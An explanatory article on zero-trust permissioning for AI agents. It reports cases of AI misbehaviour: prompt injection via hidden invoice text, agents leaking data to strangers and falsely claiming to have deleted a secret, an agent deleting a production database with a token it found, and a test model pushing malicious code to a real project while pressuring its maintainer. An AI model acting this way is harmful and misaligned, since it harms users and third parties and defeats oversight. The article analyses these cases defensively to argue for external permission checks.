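# Zero-trust permissions for AI agents in finance, medicine and procurement

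## What is zero-trust permissioning for an AI agent?

Under zero-trust permissioning, software outside an AI agent checks each of the agent's actions before it happens and refuses it unless an explicit, current permission covers it. Security engineers call this rule default deny. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent has permission to refund card payments of up to 500 dollars. It can refund 480 dollars, but it cannot refund 501, open the payroll file or change a supplier's bank details, even if nobody wrote a rule against those actions.

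An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out steps with little human supervision. The model only produces text, so to act it must write a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given values, such as "refund 480 dollars to this card". Ordinary software then reads the request and runs the function, and a check between those two steps can block it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the protocol as a consistent way for models to find and use outside tools and data.

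### Identity, permission and proof

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request, and authorisation means deciding whether to allow it. When a nurse logs in to a hospital computer, the password authenticates the nurse. The hospital must still decide whether this nurse may open a particular patient's file, and it can get that wrong even when it has identified the nurse correctly. The nurse is a principal, which means any person, organisation or program whose requests an access system recognises. An agent can also be a principal, and so can the person or company it acts for.

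An explicit permission is a recorded grant that states who may do what, to which resource, within what limits and until when. A permission is implicit when access follows from something looser, such as a job role, a place on the office network or a borrowed login.

Programs usually show their identity or permissions by attaching a piece of data called a token to a request. OAuth, the standard that the Model Context Protocol uses for authorisation, is largely a set of rules for issuing and protecting tokens. The common kind is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, including a thief who has copied it.

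Cryptography allows stricter permissions through hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a message. In practice, nobody can find two messages with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a message. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that it hasn't been altered since. An organisation can use these tools to issue a bound permission, which is valid only for a named agent and, in the strictest form, only for one exact request.

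Zero-trust permissioning is urgent because of prompt injection, an attack in which text placed in material an agent reads causes the agent to follow someone else's instructions. A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white page, to send this month's payment to a new account. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data.

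### Where the idea comes from

Most of the principles are about fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for shared mainframes, but its glossary already separates authenticating from authorising, and the paper defines a principal as the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. Three of the paper's eight design principles apply directly to agents.

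They called the first principle fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should base its decisions on permission rather than exclusion. This makes mistakes safer and easier to notice. If an administrator forgets an entry on a list of what is permitted, the system turns away a legitimate user, who complains, and the administrator fixes the list. If the forgotten entry belongs on a list of what is forbidden, the system lets someone in, and quite possibly nobody notices. This principle is now called default deny.

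Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Their third relevant principle, least privilege, is that a program should have only the access its job needs. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, which matters for agents because they can do harm without an attacker.

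These rules offer little protection if a program can bypass the component that enforces them. A 1972 study for the US Air Force, led by James P. Anderson, named this component the reference monitor and set out its requirements. It must run on every access, no program can be able to bypass it, nobody can be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A language model plainly fails the last requirement, because nobody can test how it will respond to every text it might receive. It is therefore a poor reference monitor for its own actions, however well its developers have trained it.

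Organisations long applied their strictest security checks at the edge of the network. Firewalls blocked outsiders, and organisations gave machines inside the building considerable trust just because of their location. Cloud services and remote work made the edge harder to define, and intruders who got past it faced few further checks. After a Chinese hacking campaign in 2009, Google began moving its staff to BeyondCorp, a system that gave the internal network no special trust. John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester Research, popularised the name "zero trust" for this approach in 2010, and a presidential order directed US federal agencies to adopt it in 2021.

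The standard description of zero trust is NIST's Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), by Scott Rose and three co-authors. It assumes that an attacker may already be inside the network and calls for an accurate decision on each request for access. A decision point checks the request against the organisation's policy, and an enforcement point, through which every request must pass, carries out the decision. Separating the two lets an organisation keep its policy in one place and enforce it at many points. For agents, the usual decisions are to allow the request, refuse it, or escalate it, which means holding it until an authorised person approves or rejects it.

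Special Publication 800-207 also calls for granting access one session at a time, so that permission to use one resource does not carry over to the next. This suits an employee who works in an accounting program for an hour. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in that hour, some harmless and some not, so zero-trust permissioning for agents checks each call rather than each session.

### What changes when the requester is an agent

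Companies have given logins to programs for decades, usually through service accounts, which are identities that belong to software rather than a person. A payroll program with a service account runs the same code every month, and an administrator can read that code to work out what access the program needs. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* says that an agent, by contrast, may respond to the same input in different ways and takes whatever steps its goal seems to require. It also cites a survey of 400 security leaders by the research firm Omdia, in which a slight majority of those responsible for identity regarded agents as a category of their own.

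This weakens the value of a successful login. In TechRadar's *Why 'never trust, always verify'*, an executive at Cato Networks, which sells network-security products, argues that checking the login shows only that the organisation recognises the agent, not that its next action is safe. The point holds despite the company's commercial interest, because the login happens once, before the agent has decided what to do.

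It also makes least privilege harder. Booth and colleagues ask the public how an organisation can set an agent's minimum access when it cannot fully predict, at deployment, which actions the agent will need. The grant must be wide enough for legitimate work without including access the agent doesn't need.

Another difference is that an agent, unlike a payroll program, may change its behaviour because of a sentence in an email. After such a prompt injection, the agent still has its own valid identity and tokens, so authentication detects nothing wrong. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which one party tricks a program into misusing authority granted by another.

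An agent can also act faster than a person, who often hesitates or asks a colleague before doing something drastic. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, encountered a credential mismatch during routine work and responded by erasing the company's entire production database, including backups. The company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission that let the agent run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. This is one company's account of its own accident, but it involved no attacker or stolen password, and a rule requiring escalation for deletions would have given a person the chance to stop the command.

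Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps, but few security specialists want to depend on it. When NIST asked for comments on securing agents in early 2026, the browser and search company Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers) and the security firms Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). A deterministic layer always gives the same answer to the same request under the same policy. Two policy research groups, FAI and CSET, cited attacks that got past defences against injection and jailbreaking more than 90 per cent of the time. That figure applies to attackers who adapt to the defence they face. An ordinary malicious email will succeed much less often, but adaptive attackers are the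 ones to plan for when an agent can move money.

### NIST's ten tenets

NIST's February 2026 concept paper mostly asked how to identify an agent, how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie that action back to a human authorisation, and how to keep records that nobody can alter undetected. The proposed project was limited to agents inside an enterprise, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said around 650 responses arrived, most with dozens of pages attached. More respondents favoured extending existing standards to agents than creating new ones. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses as well.

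In August NIST followed with a post warning that "model-only" guardrails are not yet equipped for the security problems agents bring. The post also listed bad habits that were returning with the new technology. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes the list, which includes shared credentials, static tokens, overly broad access and too many requests for human approval. The last is a problem because a person who has to approve everything soon stops reading the requests.

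*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Clancy, 2026), published on 27 October, is the current official statement and sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should become involved when the stakes rise. The organisation should keep what the agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try, and should record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter.

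Separating permission from decision applies the idea of a reference monitor to a language model. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and it does not expect any single tenet to be sufficient either. Stopping a confused-deputy attack, for instance, requires combining delegation rules, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions. Organisations are to apply the tenets according to risk, considering the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can reach.

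The tenets describe a design goal more than products now on sale. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all of them, and it plans laboratory demonstrations followed by a practice guide with worked examples. An executive order of September 2026 has federal agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of AI, so the project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is now called *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

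### What finance, medicine and procurement share

These three fields are a hard test for the design because many acts in them are difficult to reverse. A bank may never recover a transfer, a disclosed diagnosis can't be made private again, and a signed contract binds the buyer. In each field, a particular person is also expected to answer for the act, whether a payment approver, a clinician or a purchasing officer, and records must be kept so that an outsider can later establish who did what and on whose authority. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a hurried team gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders beyond its delegated authority, awarded contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details, with automatic approval from the finance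 system. No named person is responsible for the agent, and the auditors have only chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs to work out what happened.

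## Why should an agent's identity not decide what it may do?

A bank's computers may know exactly which AI agent has asked for a payment without knowing whether the agent should make it. The case for treating these as separate questions runs as follows:

1. Authentication shows which agent is making a request.
2. The same agent, correctly authenticated, can ask for something outside its task. It may have read planted text, made a mistake, or chosen a route to its goal that its owner never considered.
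3. The agent's identity therefore cannot show that it has permission for this particular request.

The conclusion is only that an agent's identity is not enough to decide what it may do, though the decision may well require it. Nobody disputes what a login shows, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that a genuine agent can make requests outside its task. If agents never did, an organisation could check an agent's identity once and then leave it alone, as it does with a payroll program.

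Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write the conclusion in logical notation:

> AuthN(Aᵢ) ⇏ AuthZ(Aᵢ, α, res, c, Pⱼ)

AuthN(Aᵢ), on the left, means that a system has authenticated the agent Aᵢ. AuthZ, on the right, means that the agent is authorised to perform the action α on the resource *res*, in the context c, under the policy Pⱼ. The crossed arrow means "does not imply". Authorisation depends on the action, resource, context and policy as well as the agent, and any of these four can change while the agent stays the same. For example, the shop's refund agent is still authenticated when it tries to exceed its limit, refund the wrong customer's order, or issue a refund after the shop has suspended refunds during a fraud investigation, but it is not authorised to do any of these things.

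They treat delegation, in which one principal gives another the right to act for it, in the same way:

> Delegate(U, Aᵢ, κ) ⇏ AuthZ(qᵢ)

Here a user U has given the agent authority κ over some class of operations, and qᵢ is one concrete request. Unlike a login, delegation grants the agent some authority, but it does not settle whether a particular request is allowed. When a manager lets an agent book travel, whether the agent may book a particular flight still depends on the fare, the date and the travel policy now in force. The paper also constructs a cryptographic proof that a single request satisfies a policy, but both formulas hold without that proof.

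Logic shows only that the gap is possible. An accident in the 1970s showed how an ordinary program could fall into it.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The story is true except for inessential details. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler, which translated Fortran programs into a form the machine could run, in the system directory SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file for it to write debugging information to.

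The compiler also collected statistics, which it wrote to the file STAT in the directory SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. One day a user gave BILL as the name of the file for the debugging output, and the compiler passed that name to the operating system. Because the compiler had a license for the directory, the operating system let it open the file for writing, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

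Nobody had forged an identity. The operating system knew that the compiler had made the request, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The user did not, but the system did not check this because the compiler had both the user's authority and its own, and its request to open the file did not specify which it was using. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea because users had good reasons to name files in other directories, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code.

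The licence is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that applies automatically to whatever a program asks for. An agent's login to an entire mailbox is another example, and job roles and network locations can have the same effect. If a purchasing agent changes a supplier's bank details because of a fraudulent invoice, it applies its own authority to the attacker's account number, just as the compiler applied its licence to the user's file name. The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler, which had a fixed place in its input for a file name and would never have treated the text of a Fortran program as an order.

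### Access lists and capabilities

Most systems use access lists, as Linux does for ordinary file permissions. An access list belongs to a resource and records who may use it and how. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks the file's list for the program or the user running it. A capability belongs to the requester. It is a reference to a resource that also carries permission to use it, and programs cannot forge one. An access list works roughly like a guest list at a door, and a capability like a key. A 2017 introduction on the blog Habitat Chronicles traces capabilities to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

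Capabilities would have prevented the loss at Tymshare. Instead of typing a file name, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. The user had no capability for BILL and so could not have passed one on. The compiler would have had its own capability for STAT and nothing else in the directory. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show how to do much the same on a modern Unix system. A separate program with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never has to open it by name. A capability combines designation, meaning the choice of a resource, with authorisation, and GNU's one-line definition, *confused deputy*, attributes the problem to their separation.

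A purchasing agent, for example, would receive a reference to one invoice and one supplier's account instead of a login to the whole payment system. Text in the invoice could still name a different account, but the agent could not pay it.

An agent that uses capabilities can still be confused. Many tasks require several capabilities at once, and an agent that may both read a patient's file and send email can still email the file's contents. A capability that is just a string of characters is also a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it. Access lists can work too, since an operating system that checked the user's rights as well as the compiler's would have protected the billing file. Either method can work if the system checks the authority behind the specific request, but can fail if it relies only on the program's general standing.

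### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six AI agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had an owner and ran on its own isolated virtual machine, using OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four agents used the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, access to a chat server, unrestricted command-line access and no limits on which tools they could use.

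The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes eleven cases in detail. The agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, including requests to run commands and transfer files, even when complying did not benefit the owner. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and persuaded an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent the number, a bank account and medical details unredacted.

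The agents did refuse some requests, such as one for help faking the sender of an email. But they seem to have judged requests largely by whether they looked suspicious, and a request for a list of emails doesn't look suspicious. One agent became wary and declined to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address in the same conversation.

All this time, the agents were using their own valid accounts. A stricter check on their identities would have found nothing wrong.

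These were partly failures of authentication, because nobody had established who was talking to the agents. A rule that only the owner may give orders, backed by reliable proof of who the owner was, would have stopped many of the breaches. It would not have stopped instructions hidden in an email that the owner asked the agent to read. It would also be useless for a customer-service agent, whose job is to deal with strangers. Such an agent needs permissions that specify what each person may ask it to do.

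Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. They tested an early system in which nothing outside the model restricted its tools, so the results do not show how the same agents would fare with a permission check in place.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

In those cases a person talked the agent into something, but an agent can also leave its task without outside encouragement. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The institute ran cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

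In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, and 17 of them came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

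The conditions were unusual, and the institute accepts that its own choices contributed. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules, although agents sometimes broke the rules even with correct instructions.

The internet access is an example of ambient authority. UK AISI granted it so that agents could download tools, but it also let an agent send code to a stranger's project. A list of approved websites might not have helped, because programmers often download tools from the same sites where they publish code. A check on individual requests could have allowed downloads and refused submissions. The institute has since written that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and has decided to build finer network controls into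 these challenges and to require a justification for internet access each time.

Mythos 5 may have acted this way because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They took the agent's running summary of its work, stopped just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the agent continue or asked it directly about the target.

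After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it continued the task with all 16 additions in place, it still attacked in every sample. An extra section telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Instructions normally reach a model by a more prominent route than its own summary, so the 3 in 25 may overstate how readily it ignores an order. The gap between the model's answers and its conduct is harder to dismiss, and the researchers found it in six of the seven models they tested this way. An organisation therefore can't safely ask an agent whether an action would be acceptable instead of checking the action itself.

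### But don't employees get authority from their roles?

Employers usually decide what employees may do based on who they are, and this mostly works. A purchasing officer who logs in to the ordering system can place orders without anyone approving each one. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, argue that this kind of access control assumes rational and trustworthy callers. They are promoting an extension of their own company's product, OpenKedge, but the assumption is easy to see in any office. An employer can give the purchasing officer more access than today's work requires because the officer understands the job, could lose it, and will probably ask somebody before doing something strange. The employer can't rely on any of this being true of an agent.

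Employers don't rely on roles alone even when deciding what people may do. A procurement officer probably has a spending limit, and a large order probably needs a second signature. Such a company considers the amount and the supplier as well as the officer's role. An agent's identity can likewise be one factor among several. It can even be enough on its own when the agent has a single harmless function, such as looking up published exchange rates, because the agent could then do very little wrong.

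For high-stakes actions, He and Yu would give the agent no lasting authority. The agent would submit a proposal, and if independent evaluators approved it, the system would issue a temporary identity with authority for that proposal only. An identity issued to shut down a server, for example, would allow only that action, on that server, for a set period. This procedure would be heavy for routine work, and He and Yu intend it for changes that could do serious damage.

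### Would a better-aligned model hold back?

In tests, some models attempt attacks much more often than others. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Among later Anthropic models, the rate was 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 attacked in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent.

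Choosing a better model would prevent most such attempts if these numbers carried over to ordinary work, but they may not. The later Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of its runs the model wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently had it believed them. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 also never attempted delivery, but it mainly gave practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, so it might make the attempt if an organisation gave it better tools.

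Even a reliable measure of good intentions would not solve Hardy's problem. The compiler had no intentions and worked as its programmers had designed it to. A well-meaning agent can likewise send money to a thief if it believes the invoice is genuine. Better alignment is still worth having alongside permissions because it reduces the number of bad requests, including some that the outside check would let through because they fall within the agent's permissions.

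### What identity is still for

The remaining objection is that nobody can answer for an agent's actions unless the organisation knows which agent acted. This is correct and a good reason for the separate, traceable identities in NIST's tenets. But tracing an action to an agent and its owner does not establish who is to blame. Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the leaked emails lies with the person who requested them or with whoever built the agent without adequate safeguards, but do not answer.

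An investigator also needs more than proof of identity. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish evidence of identity, authorisation and execution, because proof of who made a request does not prove that the request satisfied a policy or that the action took place. One of the *Agents of Chaos* cases shows why execution needs its own record. An agent told a researcher that it had deleted an email containing a secret, but it had instead wiped its own local email setup, and its owner found the message still in the online mailbox.

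Access systems need identity before anything goes wrong, too. A permission has to name the agent that may use it, and the decision point has to confirm that the agent presenting the permission is the one named. An administrator must also be able to withdraw a misbehaving agent's access without disturbing the other agents. If five purchasing agents share one login, the company can't tell which of them placed a bad order, and it has to stop all five to stop one.

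## What counts as an implicit permission, and should every one be refused?

An agent has an implicit permission when the systems around it would allow an action that no recorded grant covers. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent works through a receptionist's account. It can open billing records because the receptionist can, although nobody decided that it should. An auditor can test for this by asking the hospital for a record that grants this agent permission to take this action on this resource. If the hospital can only answer that the agent was already logged in, the permission is implicit. A permission with such a record is explicit, even if granting it was a bad idea.

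*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running large numbers of agents, gives a format for such a record:

> A = {principal, roles, permissions, scope, validity, source}

An explicit permission gives authority to a person, agent or organisation. Its scope limits the data, resources, purposes and places involved, and its validity covers the time limit and any revocation. Its source is the policy, contract or delegation that grants the authority. An implicit permission has no such source. Investigators may be able to work out from logs who acted and on what, but they won't find a decision to grant the permission, because nobody made one.

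### Permissions that are too broad or last too long

A wildcard is a rule that allows everything matching a pattern, such as every command that starts with "python". It is explicit, because somebody wrote it down, but it usually covers far more than the writer intended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before running most commands, and users could write rules to skip the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written such a rule for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. About 5 per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed whole programming languages, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything its user can.

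A standing permission can be narrow, such as permission for an agent to read one exchange-rate feed until December. The danger is that people forget about it. Companies that treat agents like service accounts end up with old credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In its security guidance, Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's identity stable but putting time limits on its permissions. It also warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

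The alternative is a per-task permission, which ends when the task does and doesn't have to be written by hand. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that uses trusted input to work out the most a task could need, gives each agent specific capabilities within that limit, and checks every tool call against them. Ending permissions with the task restricts how long a stolen or misused one is useful. But the system has to judge each task's needs in advance, and if it judges them too narrowly, it blocks legitimate work.

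An administrator can fix a wildcard by narrowing it and a forgotten standing permission by adding an expiry date. An implicit permission has no record to edit, so the organisation has to either write a grant or remove the access.

### Where implicit permissions come from

| Source | Example | Explicit grant that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's whole login | An agent that tidies an accountant's calendar can also read the accountant's email. | Read and edit this calendar until Friday. |
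| A job role | A purchasing agent can approve new suppliers because human buyers can. | Order from approved suppliers, up to 2,000 dollars an order, this quarter. |
| Network location | A database answers any program inside the hospital's network. | This agent may read the bed-occupancy table during the night shift. |
| A credential the agent finds | An old settings file contains a working password. | A token for this agent, this system and this task. |
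| A visible tool | A server offers "issue refund" beside "look up order". | Call "look up order" for the customer's open complaint. |
| An earlier approval | A manager approved one invoice on Monday, so the agent pays a similar one on Tuesday. | An approval that names the invoice, amount and payee. |
| Silence in the policy | An administrator installs an export tool before anyone writes a rule for it. | A rule that names the tool, its users and the files they may export. |
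| Ownership | An agent opens a cloud account and uses everything the account can do. | Use these functions of the account, after an inspection. |

Job roles are the hardest of these to classify. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines role-based access control as assigning permissions to roles, and companies normally record those assignments. A role is an explicit grant if someone created it for the agent and listed its actions, but when an agent inherits a role meant for people, nobody has decided which parts of it an agent should have. Microsoft advises building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams or the organisation chart. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues for limiting agents through a company's existing policies instead of writing new ones for them. The two suggestions are compatible if the company records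 which part of a person's access it is passing to the agent.

An agent can do damage very quickly with a credential it finds. In the PocketOS accident in April, the agent searched the company's code, found a token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the database, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. The tokens were genuine, but nobody had given them to the agent for that task.

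*AI Identity* (2026) points out that in the Model Context Protocol, an agent that has authenticated to a server can use every tool the server offers, without a separate check for each. This is a problem because the server misses the distinction *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) draws between the tools available to an agent and the tools it is authorised to call.

An earlier approval can lead a model that reviews an agent's actions, as well as the agent itself, to wrongly infer consent. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews commands before they run, so the user is asked to approve far fewer of them. Anthropic tested this reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented,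 for instance because the user had already approved something similar. The sample is small, but the errors show why an approval should specify the exact action it covers.

A policy's silence about a tool is the easiest source of implicit permission to remove, since it takes only one setting. *aiAuthZ* (2026) is a permission system that runs on a separate machine from the agent. It applies a default to any tool the policy doesn't list, and that default is initially set to deny. If an administrator changes it to allow, the system permits every unlisted tool.

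### What an agent buys or creates

Ownership can be a sound reason for access, for example when a company has a written rule that whoever creates a file can delete it. Without such a rule, an agent has only its own belief that something belongs to it, and that belief may be wrong. Anthropic's list of its agents' honest mistakes includes mistaking someone else's branch (a separate line of work in a code project) for the agent's own.

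Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, consider a harder case, in which the agent had permission to acquire the resource. Suppose an agent may spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The price is within the budget, the payment is valid and the provider delivers, so every check on the purchase passes. But the delivery includes an administrator's credential that can reach outside networks, which gives the agent powers that nobody meant it to have. Zhu and Wang call this the "post-fulfillment activation gap".

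Better payment checks can't solve this problem, because two orders may have identical records even though the provider returns a restricted machine for one and a powerful machine for the other. A check that uses only the records must produce the same result for both, so it will either allow the powerful machine or block the restricted one.

Budgets also don't limit acquisitions that cost nothing. An agent with permission for one helper could enrol four free ones under different names. It could also buy a credential, get a refund while the credential still works, and use the money to buy a second one, leaving it with both.

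Zhu and Wang's solution treats the use of a new resource as a separate decision from its purchase. It has six steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks to acquire something, and a broker, which is software between the agent and the provider, checks whether it may.
2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside the money or quota.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker sends the order.
4. **Quarantine.** The broker locks whatever comes back in a vault that the agent can't open.
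5. **Resolve.** Another component asks the provider what the resource can actually do, instead of relying on the product description. Where a detail is unknown, it assumes the most powerful possibility that the evidence allows. If it can't put a limit on the possibilities, the resource stays in quarantine.
6. **Activate.** The system decides whether the agent may use the resource, given everything else it already holds.

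After activation, the agent gets a reference that works only through the broker, and never receives the credential itself. The broker rechecks the current permissions each time the agent uses the reference.

The activation decision has to cover everything the agent holds because harmless resources can be dangerous together. A policy might let an agent hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing on the internet, but not both. The system also counts resources across all the grants that the same issuer has made to the same controller under the current policy, so an agent can't get round a limit of one helper by obtaining a second grant. Policies must satisfy this condition:

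> Φ(H₂) ∧ H₁ ⪯ H₂ ⇒ Φ(H₁)

H₁ and H₂ are collections of active resources, and Φ(H) means that the policy accepts the collection H. H₁ ⪯ H₂ means that H₁ can be obtained from H₂ by removing resources or narrowing what they can do. If the policy accepts a collection, it also accepts any reduced version of it. An administrator can therefore always remove access without breaching the policy.

Cloud companies already do part of this. Amazon's cloud service requires one permission to launch a machine and another to attach a particular role to it, and Google has a similar rule. Zhu and Wang extend the idea to accounts, credentials, services and other agents.

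In 60 simulated cases covering five kinds of resource, the system accepted all 20 legitimate acquisitions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six simpler checks, which looked only at things like the price or the login's scope, accepted all 60. The cases were built to pass those checks, so this result doesn't measure how often real payment systems fail. In a further test with real software containers on a local machine, both legitimate runs finished and none of the 16 unsafe runs started a container without authorisation. However, no model chose the actions and no outside provider took part. The design works only if every acquisition goes through the broker. Many online services show a new key directly to whoever signs up, so an agent that signs up by itself would have the key before any quarantine could begin.

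### Why a regulated institution might refuse them all

A bank or hospital may have to show an outsider who permitted an agent's action and that the agent could not have exceeded its mandate, and implicit permissions make both difficult to show.

An institution needs a record of each permission to show who authorised an action. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool an agent called but not who authorised the action, under what role, or whether it was within the intended scope. A person who lends an agent a login doesn't thereby authorise everything the agent does with it. For example, an accountant who lets an agent tidy a calendar hasn't agreed to let it read payroll emails.

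To show that the agent could not have exceeded its mandate, the institution needs a complete list of what the agent could do. Under default deny, that list is the set of grants. If implicit permissions also count, the list must include every password the agent can reach, every tool that someone might later install, and combinations of permissions. Microsoft warns that an agent's connections to a mailbox and a code repository, for example, may each seem low-risk but together can let it link data and act in ways nobody approved as a combination. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* states that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

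Evidence suggests that institutions can't count on AI agents to leave spare access alone as most employees would, which weakens the case for allowing it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools that had modest privileges and three with greater ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six models each used a more powerful tool before trying all the modest ones in over 30 per cent of tasks. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9 per cent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

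Temporary faults made this worse. The simulation sometimes returned one, such as a connection error, when a model used a modest tool. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. The models broke no rule, since they had access to all six tools. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, even a cautious model switched to more powerful tools when its first attempts failed, as they commonly do in real work.

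*FORTIS* (2026) found a related behaviour under ordinary conditions, without an attacker. When a tool lacked an optional feature, models treated this as implicit permission to use a more powerful tool that had it.

### The case for default permissions

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues for matching permissions to the stakes. For routine tasks that matter little and are easy to undo, agents would get "default standing permissions" based on attributes that a system can verify, such as membership of an organisation, a current safety certificate or a reputation score above some threshold. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, agents would get access only when they needed it and only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate.

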